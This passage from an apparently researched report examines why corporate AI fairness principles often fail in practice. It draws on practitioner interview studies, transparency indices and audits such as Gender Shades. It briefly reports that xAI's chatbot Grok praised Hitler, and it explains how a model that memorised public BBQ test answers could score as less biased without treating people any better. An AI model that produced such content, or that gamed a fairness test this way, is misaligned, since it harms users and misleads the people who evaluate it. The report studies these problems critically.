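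Jobin and colleagues concluded that the documents mostly agree on the names of the principles but differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. The agreement on names also comes mostly from rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own. Google wrote in 2018 that the distinction between fair and unfair bias differs between cultures, so this agreement is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would consider fair.

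### Why principles work better in medicine

Even a real consensus might achieve little. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). Those principles have influenced how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt thinks they depend on four conditions that AI development doesn't meet:

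1. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty, which obliges them to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long professional history that defines what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
3. Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents help doctors turn principles into decisions. AI developers lack methods that anyone has shown to work in commercial settings.
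4. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. A software engineer usually needs no licence, and a professional body can do little more than expel a member.

The first condition matters a great deal for the hiring product. A doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, but in hiring, the employer wants good staff at low cost, the applicant wants the job, and the developer wants to sell software to the employer. Nobody involved in building the product has a duty to put the applicant first.

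Mittelstadt also calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally interpret it in conflicting ways because of their political and philosophical beliefs. Two companies that sign the same fairness principle may therefore not discover that they disagree about its meaning until they compare their products.

Mittelstadt supports the argument with research on codes of conduct in other fields. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes make a difference only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them. This is a good reason to expect little from a principles page alone and more from an internal standard that reviewers enforce.

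AI development may still acquire institutions like medicine's, which took a very long time to develop. The American Medical Association's first code, written in 1847, was mainly about professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed in 1947, after Nazi atrocities, and US research rules of the 1970s were a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Scandals and laws seem to have driven much of this change, so medicine's history gives little reason to rely on principles in the meantime.

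The comparison with medicine also fits some AI products better than others. A doctor who uses Google's eye-screening system still has a duty to the patient, so medicine's safeguards partly cover the software. Mittelstadt would extend some of those safeguards by licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition. He also wants to focus less on the ethics of individual developers and more on the businesses that employ them.

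### Fairness as a problem for experts

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) object to how such statements frame ethics. If a company treats unfairness as a flaw in product design, designers and other experts are the obvious people to fix it. With experts in charge, the company's business decisions get less scrutiny and the public has no say in them. Mittelstadt quotes the conclusion that ethical problems then remain "fundamentally technical, shielded from democratic intervention".

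In the hiring case, a team could spend months looking for the right threshold for group B without anyone asking whether software should interview people at all. Applicants might care more about that question than about the threshold.

Hagendorff provides some support for this view. People have already developed technical fixes for accountability, privacy and fairness, the topics that came up most often in the guidelines he reviewed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because fairness would also come up often if the people writing guidelines thought discrimination was important.

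A company's ethics work can extend beyond design, and companies sometimes decide against a whole type of product. Microsoft retired its tools for inferring emotions from faces, and Google's 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue. The complaint about democracy still applies, because the companies made both decisions themselves and Google later deleted its list.

### The charge of "ethics washing"

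Critics use the term "ethics washing" for two charges, one milder than the other. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, describe it as adopting ethical commitments without changing the priorities or practices underneath. Hagendorff makes the more serious charge that companies use ethics to hold off the law. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies publish principles that nobody can enforce.
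2. Lawmakers take the principles as a sign that the industry can govern itself.
3. They therefore put off making binding rules.
4. Companies continue practices that those rules would have stopped.

The first step is largely right about public principles. The second and third are about how lawmakers behave, which nobody can determine by reading company documents.

History offers some evidence against the view that company principles delay regulation. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) compares AI with data protection. The OECD issued data protection principles in 1980, and the European Union adopted its directive in 1995. The OECD issued its AI principles in 2019, and the EU proposed a law in April 2021. By the paper's estimate, AI moved from widespread discussion of principles to proposed EU law about twice as fast as data protection did. The many company principles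 published after 2016 didn't stop Europe from legislating. They may still have weakened the law, or had more effect on lawmakers elsewhere.

One can assess the milder charge by looking at what a company did differently after it published its principles. Microsoft promised fairness in January 2018 but improved its speech recognition tests only after the outside study of March 2020. So its commitment contributed to the change, but the study's embarrassing results were also needed.

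Either charge can be true of a company without the other. For example, a company might lobby hard against regulation and still make its products fairer. Hagendorff notes that when Google asked for more specific AI laws in 2019, its requests remained "relatively vague and superficial".

### Explanations that don't assume bad motives

Schiff and colleagues accept that some of these criticisms may apply to some companies, but prefer a more charitable view. A company contains competing groups, so its principles can reflect real concern, commercial calculation and a wish to look good at once. They give five reasons why even a well-meaning company may fail to act on its principles. The second column applies each reason to the hiring product.

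| Reason | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| AI's effects are complex | Engineers test one model, but many employers use it and all reject the same people |
| Responsibility is divided | Engineers expect managers to think about fairness, and managers expect the engineers to |
| Disciplines think differently | An engineer wants one number, while a sociologist wants to discuss unequal schools |
| There are too many tools | The team can't tell which of the available methods has worked elsewhere |
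| Technical and other staff work apart | An ethics board first sees the product when it is too late to change the design |

The fourth reason is that there are too many tools to compare easily. Schiff and colleagues cite a review that had found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI by 2019, many of them without practical guidance. A team has limited time to compare them, and researchers had tested few of them well enough to say which work best in which situations.

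The right remedy depends on why a company fails to act on its principles. Training, clearer guidance and mixed teams would help a company that doesn't know how to act on them, but would do little for one that doesn't want to. Schiff and colleagues recommend impact assessments that measure effects on people throughout the product's life, with the public taking part. A company could carry out such an assessment sincerely, but it could also fill in the forms and change nothing.

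Microsoft has a stopping rule for its website's AI agent but had none in its 2022 fairness goals, so lack of knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. Part of the reason may be that it is easier to agree on whether an answer about a product's price is correct than on how large a gap between groups is fair.

### What general principles are good for

Defenders of principles can point out that general statements often come before detailed rules. Data protection law in Europe developed this way, and so did Microsoft's rules: the company published principles in 2018 and wrote its first internal standard in 2019. This order doesn't prove that the principles caused the rules, because public concern about a technology could produce both. General principles are also easier to agree on when nobody yet knows what a technology will do.

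A second defence is that principles give employees something to appeal to. In 2020, Google engineers who thought a product was unfair could point to the company's public list of sensitive traits, but they can't do that today. Mittelstadt sees some hope in protests by Google's employees, but adds that people who act on conscience often face serious personal consequences, and that users shouldn't have to depend on them doing so.

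The third defence is that companies can make a vague principle specific. Percy and colleagues did this at Playtech, a gambling software company that employed most of them. Playtech uses models to identify customers at risk of harm from gambling. In one operator's model, they found a bias in favour of women, measured by the true positive rate (the share of at-risk gamblers whom the model identifies). Their adjustment cut the difference between men and women by 44% but made the model somewhat less accurate overall.

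"Avoid bias" had become a claim that others could check and dispute. A critic could ask, for example, whether the remaining 56% of the gap was acceptable, which couldn't be settled from the principle or the measurement. If women's rate had originally been 10 points higher than men's, it would still be 5.6 points higher.

People who favour this approach disagree about who should do the work. Percy and colleagues want each industry to develop its own measures and processes, leading eventually to outside accreditation. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* instead recommends shared platforms where people with different kinds of knowledge work out what a principle means in a given context. For the hiring product, Percy and colleagues' proposal would probably be quicker, but a shared platform would be more likely to include applicants.

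### Is there a gap at all?

Most of these arguments assume that a company first adopts principles and then either follows them or falls short. Ruster and Davis (2025) question that assumption in *The Gaps that Never Were*. Researchers and companies talk of a "gap" between principles and practices and try to "bridge" it with toolkits, guidelines and frameworks. The problem persists despite the large number of these tools, so Ruster and Davis examine the gap metaphor.

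Ruster and Davis identify three ideas in the metaphor of a bridge between principles and practices. Separation means that principles are in one place and practices in another. Linearity means that work moves in one direction, from the principle to the product. Stasis means that neither changes while the company builds the bridge. Ruster and Davis then did fieldwork with three AI start-ups that were actively revising their principles and practices. The metaphor didn't fit these companies, because principles and practices were part of the same work, each influenced the other, and values changed with time and circumstances.

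This describes Microsoft's experience with speech recognition well. The company failed to apply its fairness principle, but it learned from the failure what the principle requires of a speech recogniser. If a company works out what fairness means through its products, another toolkit for applying a fixed principle will be of limited help.

However, three start-ups are a small sample, and they differ from large technology companies. In a start-up, the people who write the principles may also write the code, whereas at Microsoft or Meta thousands of engineers receive rules that someone else wrote, so principles and practice are more separate. The three start-ups were also already working on the problem. A company that publishes a list of principles and forgets about it may have the gap that Ruster and Davis doubt.

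Their view also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a company, because a company can hardly break a principle that changes whenever its practice does. Google shortened its promise on bias after seven years of experience with AI products. This could be a natural development of its values or a retreat, and readers can't tell which because Google's explanation of the new principles didn't mention bias. A company that wants its principles to develop should therefore keep the old versions available and give a reason for each change.

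Do-Ngoc and Carmel also think that principles and practices shape each other, and add that many ethical choices look like technical ones. They interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems used against human trafficking. Such systems may treat certain features of escort adverts as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in adverts for consensual sex work. Choosing which features count as signs is a decision about data, but it also determines whom the system wrongly flags. The hiring employer makes the same kind of choice when it decides whose ratings define "qualified".

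Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field partly because people in it are strongly committed to a social purpose, yet those people disagreed about what responsible action required. Commercial motives therefore can't be the only reason that principles and products diverge, although they may be the main reason in companies that sell hiring software.

*Responsible AI: The Good, The Bad, The AI* (2026) also treats the gap as a conceptual mistake. It argues that organisations look for the best trade-off between value and responsibility, when the two form a paradox that they have to keep managing. This may be sound advice for a board of directors, but it is less helpful to the team behind the hiring model, which has to choose a threshold before launch.

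### A checklist for company texts

The studies suggest five questions for judging whether a text has operational content, meaning that it specifies what someone should do and allows others to check whether they did it.

1. Who must act? MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that few companies with published principles define who is responsible for embedding them in daily work.
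2. What do they measure? Percy and colleagues quote a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, which found that the vast majority of AI principles say very little about measurement or enforcement.
3. What limit applies? Without one, no measurement can count as a failure.
4. Who checks? Jobin and colleagues found that the documents left it unclear who should enforce ethical oversight.
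5. What follows a failure? Mittelstadt considers outside sanctions essential to making a code work.

The table applies these questions to Google's current principles, Facebook's 2021 pillar on fairness and inclusion, and the quality-of-service goal (F1) in Microsoft's 2022 Standard. A text gets 2 points for a clear answer, 1 for a partial answer and 0 for none. The points depend on clarity, so a lenient rule can score as well as a strict one.

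| Question | Google | Facebook | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | 1: the company | 1: the company | 2: the product team |
| What do they measure? | 1: testing, with no measure | 1: whether products "work equally well" | 2: performance for each group at risk |
| What limit applies? | 0 | 1: no difference, if "equally" is literal | 1: whatever the team chooses |
| Who checks? | 1: human oversight, by nobody in particular | 0: councils advise but don't check | 1: reviewers, who may not see the limit |
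| What follows a failure? | 0 | 0 | 2: reconsider the design, record reasons, tell customers |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Google's and Facebook's principles score points for different things. Google lists activities without setting a standard for their results. Facebook sets a standard but doesn't say who must check whether it is met. A text that included both the activities and the standard would be noticeably better than either company's.

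Microsoft has an advantage in this comparison because its text is a rulebook, while Google's and Meta's are public principles. Microsoft's own public principle, "AI systems should treat all people fairly", would score 0, since it doesn't even say who must act. Google and Meta may have internal rules that would score as well as F1, but readers can't score unpublished rules. Microsoft has also since replaced the text that scored 8.

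Another reader could easily score some of these a point higher or lower, which is why Jobin and colleagues had two people sort their tags. The tie between Google and Facebook therefore means little, but the five-point difference from Microsoft would probably remain with a different reader. A high score doesn't mean a product is fair, because teams set their own limits under F1.

A short public principle could still score well. For example, a company could write: "Before each release, the product team will publish its chosen fairness measure, the gaps between demographic groups and its limit on them, and a reviewer outside the team must approve any release that exceeds the limit." That is 36 words, compared with 59 in Google's 2018 passage on bias. It would score 9, losing a point because the product team sets its own limit.

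## What have researchers found by studying the people who apply the principles?

Even a clearly written principle depends on employees having the time, skill and authority to apply it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of these employees, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people in industry. The studies cover privacy, transparency and safety as well as fairness.

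Researchers have found that companies test for fairness more routinely than they used to, but that their staff still lack training, support and tools that suit their products. More than 120 of the papers reported too little expertise, more than 120 reported that companies put other work first, and more than 100 found that the available rules and tools were too general.

### From accident to routine

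In the early studies, many participants had never tested a product for fairness. Those who had were usually responding to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. Some discovered biases by chance or began checking after a casual conversation at work.

Many participants in studies published after 2023 described established procedures. According to Deng and colleagues, Smith and colleagues found specialists with dedicated processes for fairness testing, and Voria and colleagues found that testing had become a habit for some developers. Some teams now consider bias while still deciding what a product should predict.

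The evidence for this change is weaker than one might expect from the number 161. The review cites eight studies for the lack of testing in early years and seven for the later procedures. Together, these studies don't measure how many companies tested for fairness in each period. Later researchers may also have interviewed more specialists simply because companies had hired more of them. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but that shift in attitude doesn't show that companies tested for fairness.

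Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Interview studies are good at showing how fairness work goes wrong inside a company, but they can't show how often that happens or whether a particular remedy works.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for it. Their conclusions aren't flattering to technology companies, so there is no obvious favouritism, but the authors may share the field's assumptions about what matters. Some of their statistics also need to be read with care. For example, they report that 130 of the 161 papers (81%) included participants from the United States, but later give a US figure of 38%. These slips don't affect the main findings, which come from reading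 the papers.

### Waiting for complaints

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products. Later researchers use this study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, as a baseline more often than any other.

Interviewees often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said a team had to release its model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." Waiting for complaints misses everyone who doesn't know they have a reason to complain. A rejected job applicant, for example, sees only one decision and can't tell that the model rejects similar people more often.

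Of about 170 survey respondents who answered a question on whether their team had found possible fairness problems, 49% said yes, and 80% of the others suspected they had missed some. Yet only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, while 36% said it gave fairness none.

Ordinary teams may have been doing even less. The researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had attracted bad press, and asked participants to pass on the invitation, so they probably reached people who cared more about fairness than most.

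Product teams were more likely to change the data than academic researchers, who had mostly treated it as fixed and tried to correct the models. Of the roughly 56 respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 73% said they had collected more data.

Collecting more data can be expensive. One team needed high-scoring essays by African American students to train a fair essay-scoring system, but had very few. If 2% of the available essays deserved high scores, the team would have to pay people to score about 5,000 to find 100. It is also hard to know how much data is enough. A developer on an image captioning product said it could take two weeks to find out whether a given amount was enough, so a team that discovers a problem a month before launch has time for about two attempts.

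Sometimes nobody on the team knows what data to collect. Customers complained that one captioning product often misidentified celebrities from certain countries. The developer could recognise Beyoncé, but not the Taiwanese celebrities whose pictures were missing.

### Launch dates and targets

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees' colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation might delay a launch.

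Product managers controlled the time and money for tasks such as relabelling a data set. They often brought in the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when a serious change could mean missing the launch date. The ethics staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily.

Companies also rewarded employees for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, but fairness rarely had a comparable target. An intern at one large company had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Microsoft's 2022 Standard left that question to its teams.

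Pressure to launch is probably the best-supported explanation for why fairness work stalls. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) heard about it from people at 12 companies in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. For the newest of these interview studies, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people across 23 countries and found that teams still frequently put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. With about one person per country, they couldn't compare countries, but their results suggest the problem isn't confined to Silicon Valley.

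Separate groups of researchers reached this conclusion, which also strengthens it. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research co-wrote the 2026 review, the Holstein study and the checklist study, so those three are not fully independent. Neither worked on the studies by Ali's and Boufaied's groups.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, however. Many of Ali's participants contrasted the informal handling of ethics with the established checks for privacy and security. Those checks also take time, and companies have decided to allow for it.

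### Responsibility without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose jobs included responsible-AI projects. The most common difficulties were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that changed only under outside pressure. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product.

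The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly had no such power. A former engineer at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would support the team in delaying a launch. Staff relied on persuasion and personal relationships instead. One staff member rarely used the word "fairness" with product teams, and offered to help them make a better product.

This tactic works when fairness and quality coincide, as when a company improves a speech recogniser so that it works for more customers. It is less useful otherwise. For example, an employer may be satisfied with a hiring model that wrongly rejects qualified people, because the employer never finds out how good they were.

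Relationships are also easy to lose when companies reorganise. Several participants complained that this happened often, and the intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisation plausibly stalls work, but the evidence for this comes from fewer people than the evidence on deadlines.

Some managers see no need for the specialists. A director at a large company said he had never had to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and five of them had not heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. That is surprising, though six people are far too few for an estimate.

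Employees who object without formal authority take a personal risk. One interviewee left a company where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and had no protection if he did. In the checklist study, one participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared for their careers. Several of Ali's participants believed that the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. That is plausible, but interviews with so few people can't measure how much greater.

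Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused to talk because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. These refusals might have skewed the findings. The study understates the problem if the people at most risk stayed silent, but overstates it if dissatisfied employees were more willing to talk.

Employees sometimes make up for unclear responsibilities by doing work outside their job description. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found people taking on "bridging" roles, in which they explained fairness to colleagues in other jobs and helped them agree on what to expect from a test. This work is valuable, but a company that relies on it may lose the knowledge when one person leaves.

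### The customer chooses the measure

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 people from ten teams at three companies. They asked the teams to plan a test comparing their product's performance across demographic groups. Seven teams completed the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to keep planning between workshops, but none of them did.

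Choosing a measure was easy for a few products, such as speech recognition, where teams normally count wrong words, but most teams had no standard measure. One such team, which made a text prediction tool, usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions. A team member pointed out that this didn't show whether the tool was achieving what they wanted, because two groups of users might accept suggestions equally often even though only one group also received offensive suggestions.

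A team building a fraud detector had to satisfy one side that wanted the model to be as strict as possible and a business side that didn't want it to flag almost every client. One team member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team gave in to the business side, and the team's manager said the customer defined the best measure. The customers were the companies running money-transfer platforms. The people whom the model might wrongly flag for fraud took no part in the discussion.

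The researchers found that business priorities influenced the choice of measures in other teams too, not just this one. The hiring product's customer is the employer, who would probably choose precision. In the earlier calculation, fewer people from group B were selected when precision was made equal. A team could therefore do careful fairness work and meet its customer's target while reducing the number of jobs that go to group B.

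### Testing without the right data

Teams in both large studies struggled to find out who belonged to which group. A member of a team working on a product that identifies skills in résumés said the team had no approved way to collect this information. The company's privacy rules protected people's personal information but also prevented the team from checking how the product treated them.

There is good evidence that missing demographic data makes it harder to test systems for fairness. In the Holstein survey, 70% of those asked said that tools for testing without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful. A team working on automated hiring built a tool called the "SETHtimator" to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but it was unreliable and the team decided not to use it. Meta's researchers also reported that missing data had sometimes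 prevented them from analysing a system.

Some of the teams in the workshops had used, or considered using, data from their own employees. One participant warned that such a test would include only people who "type like us, talk like us". If the team in the earlier example tested its speech recogniser only on employees in quiet offices, it would get 11% of words wrong for accent Z and meet both of the team's limits, but it would get 17% wrong for customers with that accent.

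The problem gets harder when one company builds a product on another's model. The company selling the product may hold the data about its users, while the model's developer knows how it trained the model, so neither can easily investigate a gap alone. Deng and colleagues expect this to become a critical challenge as more companies use generative AI.

### Fear of journalists and lawyers

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 people from 13 companies what had persuaded their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity. Six said it was useful to have a list of other companies' failures to show managers.

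The same fear can also discourage good work. One participant's company was working on responsible AI but was afraid to discuss the work publicly, or make it visible in any other way, in case it attracted criticism. Another participant pointed out that even a weak lawsuit could be damaging if it reached discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

A cautious company might therefore prefer not to record a gap, since a document showing a 21-point difference in selection rates would be very useful to an applicant suing for discrimination. But this explanation has much less support than launch pressure or missing data. The participant who mentioned discovery was explaining why companies might pay more attention to responsible AI, and didn't describe a company that had stopped measuring. Such behaviour would also be hard to find through interviews, because anyone who knew about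 it would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Toolkits in untrained hands

Fairness toolkits don't help much if their users misunderstand the results. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, researchers asked people in industry to think aloud as they used the toolkits, then ran a survey to see how widely the findings applied. According to the 2026 review, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex.

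This often fails because other information can stand in for the deleted column. For instance, a hiring model that rejects people with career breaks will probably still reject more women than men. If the team has also deleted the column from its test data, it can't detect the difference.

In a 2023 study that the review also describes, many participants applied every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Interviewers found that people confused basic measures in 2021, and found the same in 2025. The growing use of toolkits is therefore a poor guide to how well companies test. People need to learn what the measures mean, and Deng and colleagues report that many researchers want companies to provide training and mentoring.

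### Would a checklist help?

Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on 37 products and projects. They knew that checklists can fail. Airline pilots had skipped items that seemed redundant, sometimes with disastrous results, and surgeons had at first refused to use checklists.

Participants mainly wanted fairness to become an official part of the process. One said that when a team is short of time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". A required step would also make it easier to raise a concern without looking like a troublemaker.

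The practitioners' main worry was that teams would tick the boxes without thinking. Some feared that numerical thresholds would make this worse, because a team could meet the number without making the product fairer. The researchers left thresholds out and wrote checklist items that ask teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria. The concern about thresholds is a better argument for letting teams set their own limits than any Microsoft gave in its 2022 Standard.

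In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how teams have since adapted such checklists to their own products. Adapting a checklist is good evidence that a team is using it, but much weaker evidence that the product becomes fairer, since the team could remove the most difficult items as it adapts the list.

A company could test the checklist by giving it to 20 randomly chosen product teams, letting another 20 work as usual, and having people outside the teams measure how each product's results differ between groups of people before launch. Such experiments would be hard to arrange because products differ and companies guard their results. But they would probably add more than another set of interviews about the same obstacles that more than a hundred papers have already described.

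Deng and colleagues also want researchers to spend less effort listing known problems and more testing solutions inside companies. They recommend that companies build fairness work into product reviews and launch decisions, and give named people the staff and authority to act on concerns. They warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator but don't change its products. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required impact assessments and committee approval for sensitive products. They usually liked the system, but that doesn't show whether the committees ever stopped anything.

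Most of the 161 studies concern older systems that predict or classify, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to companies developing the most capable generative models. Deng and colleagues say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind next. Pressure to launch products is unlikely to be lower at these companies. Fairness may also be harder to test, because a chatbot can produce far more kinds of output than a hiring model that only accepts or rejects, and it is often unclear which groups those outputs affect.

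## What can outsiders check or enforce?

Interviews can explain why fairness work stalls inside a company, but they seldom reveal how large the gaps in its products are. Outsiders have to find those figures in the company's publications or measure the gaps without its help. Even if the results are damning, the company doesn't have to act unless a law requires it to and someone is willing to enforce that law.

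### Which fairness results do companies publish?

For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI looked up which test results developers had reported for seven leading models. The review covered nine tests of general capability, such as mathematics and programming, and nine tests of safety and responsible AI.

| Model | Capability results reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI results reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
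| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results. OpenAI's only responsible-AI result came from StrongREJECT, a security test. So at most two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large, had a reported score on BBQ, the set of trick questions about stereotypes. Companies have since released newer models, and their reporting may have improved.

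Stanford HAI reports that developers run their own responsible-AI evaluations but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It also notes that a universal fairness score is difficult because a measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit a clinical diagnosis. This is a good reason not to rank every model by one fairness number, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since a company that sells a hiring product could publish that product's selection gap and name the measure it used.

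Independent evaluators don't make up for the missing results. The best-known ones, such as Epoch and Artificial Analysis, mostly test reasoning, programming and similar skills.

Outsiders can also draw on reports of harm. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors review submissions based on journalism and other public sources, so the database mostly captures failures that somebody noticed. Users could share screenshots when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable evidence to share.

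### Are companies becoming more open?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The indicators cover topics such as the sources of training data, energy use and the models' effects on the economy.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
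|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 happened because the researchers invited companies to submit reports. In response, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. The new companies don't account for all of the fall, because six companies scored in 2024 also lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder questions may account for part of those losses, but all six companies faced the same questions, so the difference between Meta's loss and Google's is better evidence of a change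 than the fall in the average. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. Microsoft was not among the 13 companies scored in 2025.

The index measures transparency, not fairness. One of its original indicators was whether a developer tests for unintentional risks, such as bias, before release. A developer could earn that point by publishing an awful result. This is reasonable for a transparency index, because customers can act on a result only if it is published.

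Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the questions used to test its models. This matters for BBQ, whose questions have been public since 2021. For example, if a model that would get a bias score of 0.10 on unseen questions had memorised the correct answers to half of the BBQ questions, its score would fall to 0.05 without any change in how it treats people.

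IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to rank high.

### What happened when researchers named companies

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The study didn't need any company's cooperation, because anyone could pay to use these programs.

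The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person as a man or a woman and as having lighter or darker skin, then compared the programs' error rates across the four combinations. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested or named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

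| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate in *Gender Shades* | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it, and all three improved. The two companies it didn't name had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the publicity. The differences are too large to be due to chance. The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, which puts the 95% confidence interval for Amazon's error rate on that group at about 26% to 37%.

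This is good evidence, though not proof, that naming companies changed their behaviour. There were only five companies, and nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first round. Microsoft, Megvii and IBM might have planned their updates anyway. Similarly, Microsoft improved its speech recognition tests after an outside study had embarrassed the industry.

The second audit also checked companies' claims about their own progress. IBM reported an almost tenfold fall in its error rate for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found that the rate had roughly halved. IBM had used its own test, and its use of different photographs could explain much of the gap. Even so, a customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

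Publicity worked under favourable conditions. The researchers had an answer they could treat as correct for each photograph, and the companies could fix the problem while also making their programs more accurate overall. An outsider would find the hiring model much harder to audit. The employer controls access to it, nobody outside knows which applicants are qualified, and closing the gap in selection rates may mean accepting more mistakes.

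A company can also tune its product to a known test. If engineers tuned their program on the same parliamentary photographs, it could improve on those faces more than on others. A later audit should therefore use new photographs.

### What an audit can and can't settle

An auditor who can't see inside a system has to send it inputs and study the outputs. Researchers call this a black-box audit. *Gender Shades* was one, and researchers are now developing similar methods for language models.

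*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats the answers that the auditor collects as the only trusted information. Companies write their own technical documents and transparency reports, and an outside auditor can't verify them. This rule protects the auditor from false claims, but it also excludes true ones. An auditor who ignored Microsoft's documents would not know which groups its engineers had already identified as at risk. A sensible compromise is to use a company's documents to decide what to test, and the auditor's own results to decide whether the product passed.

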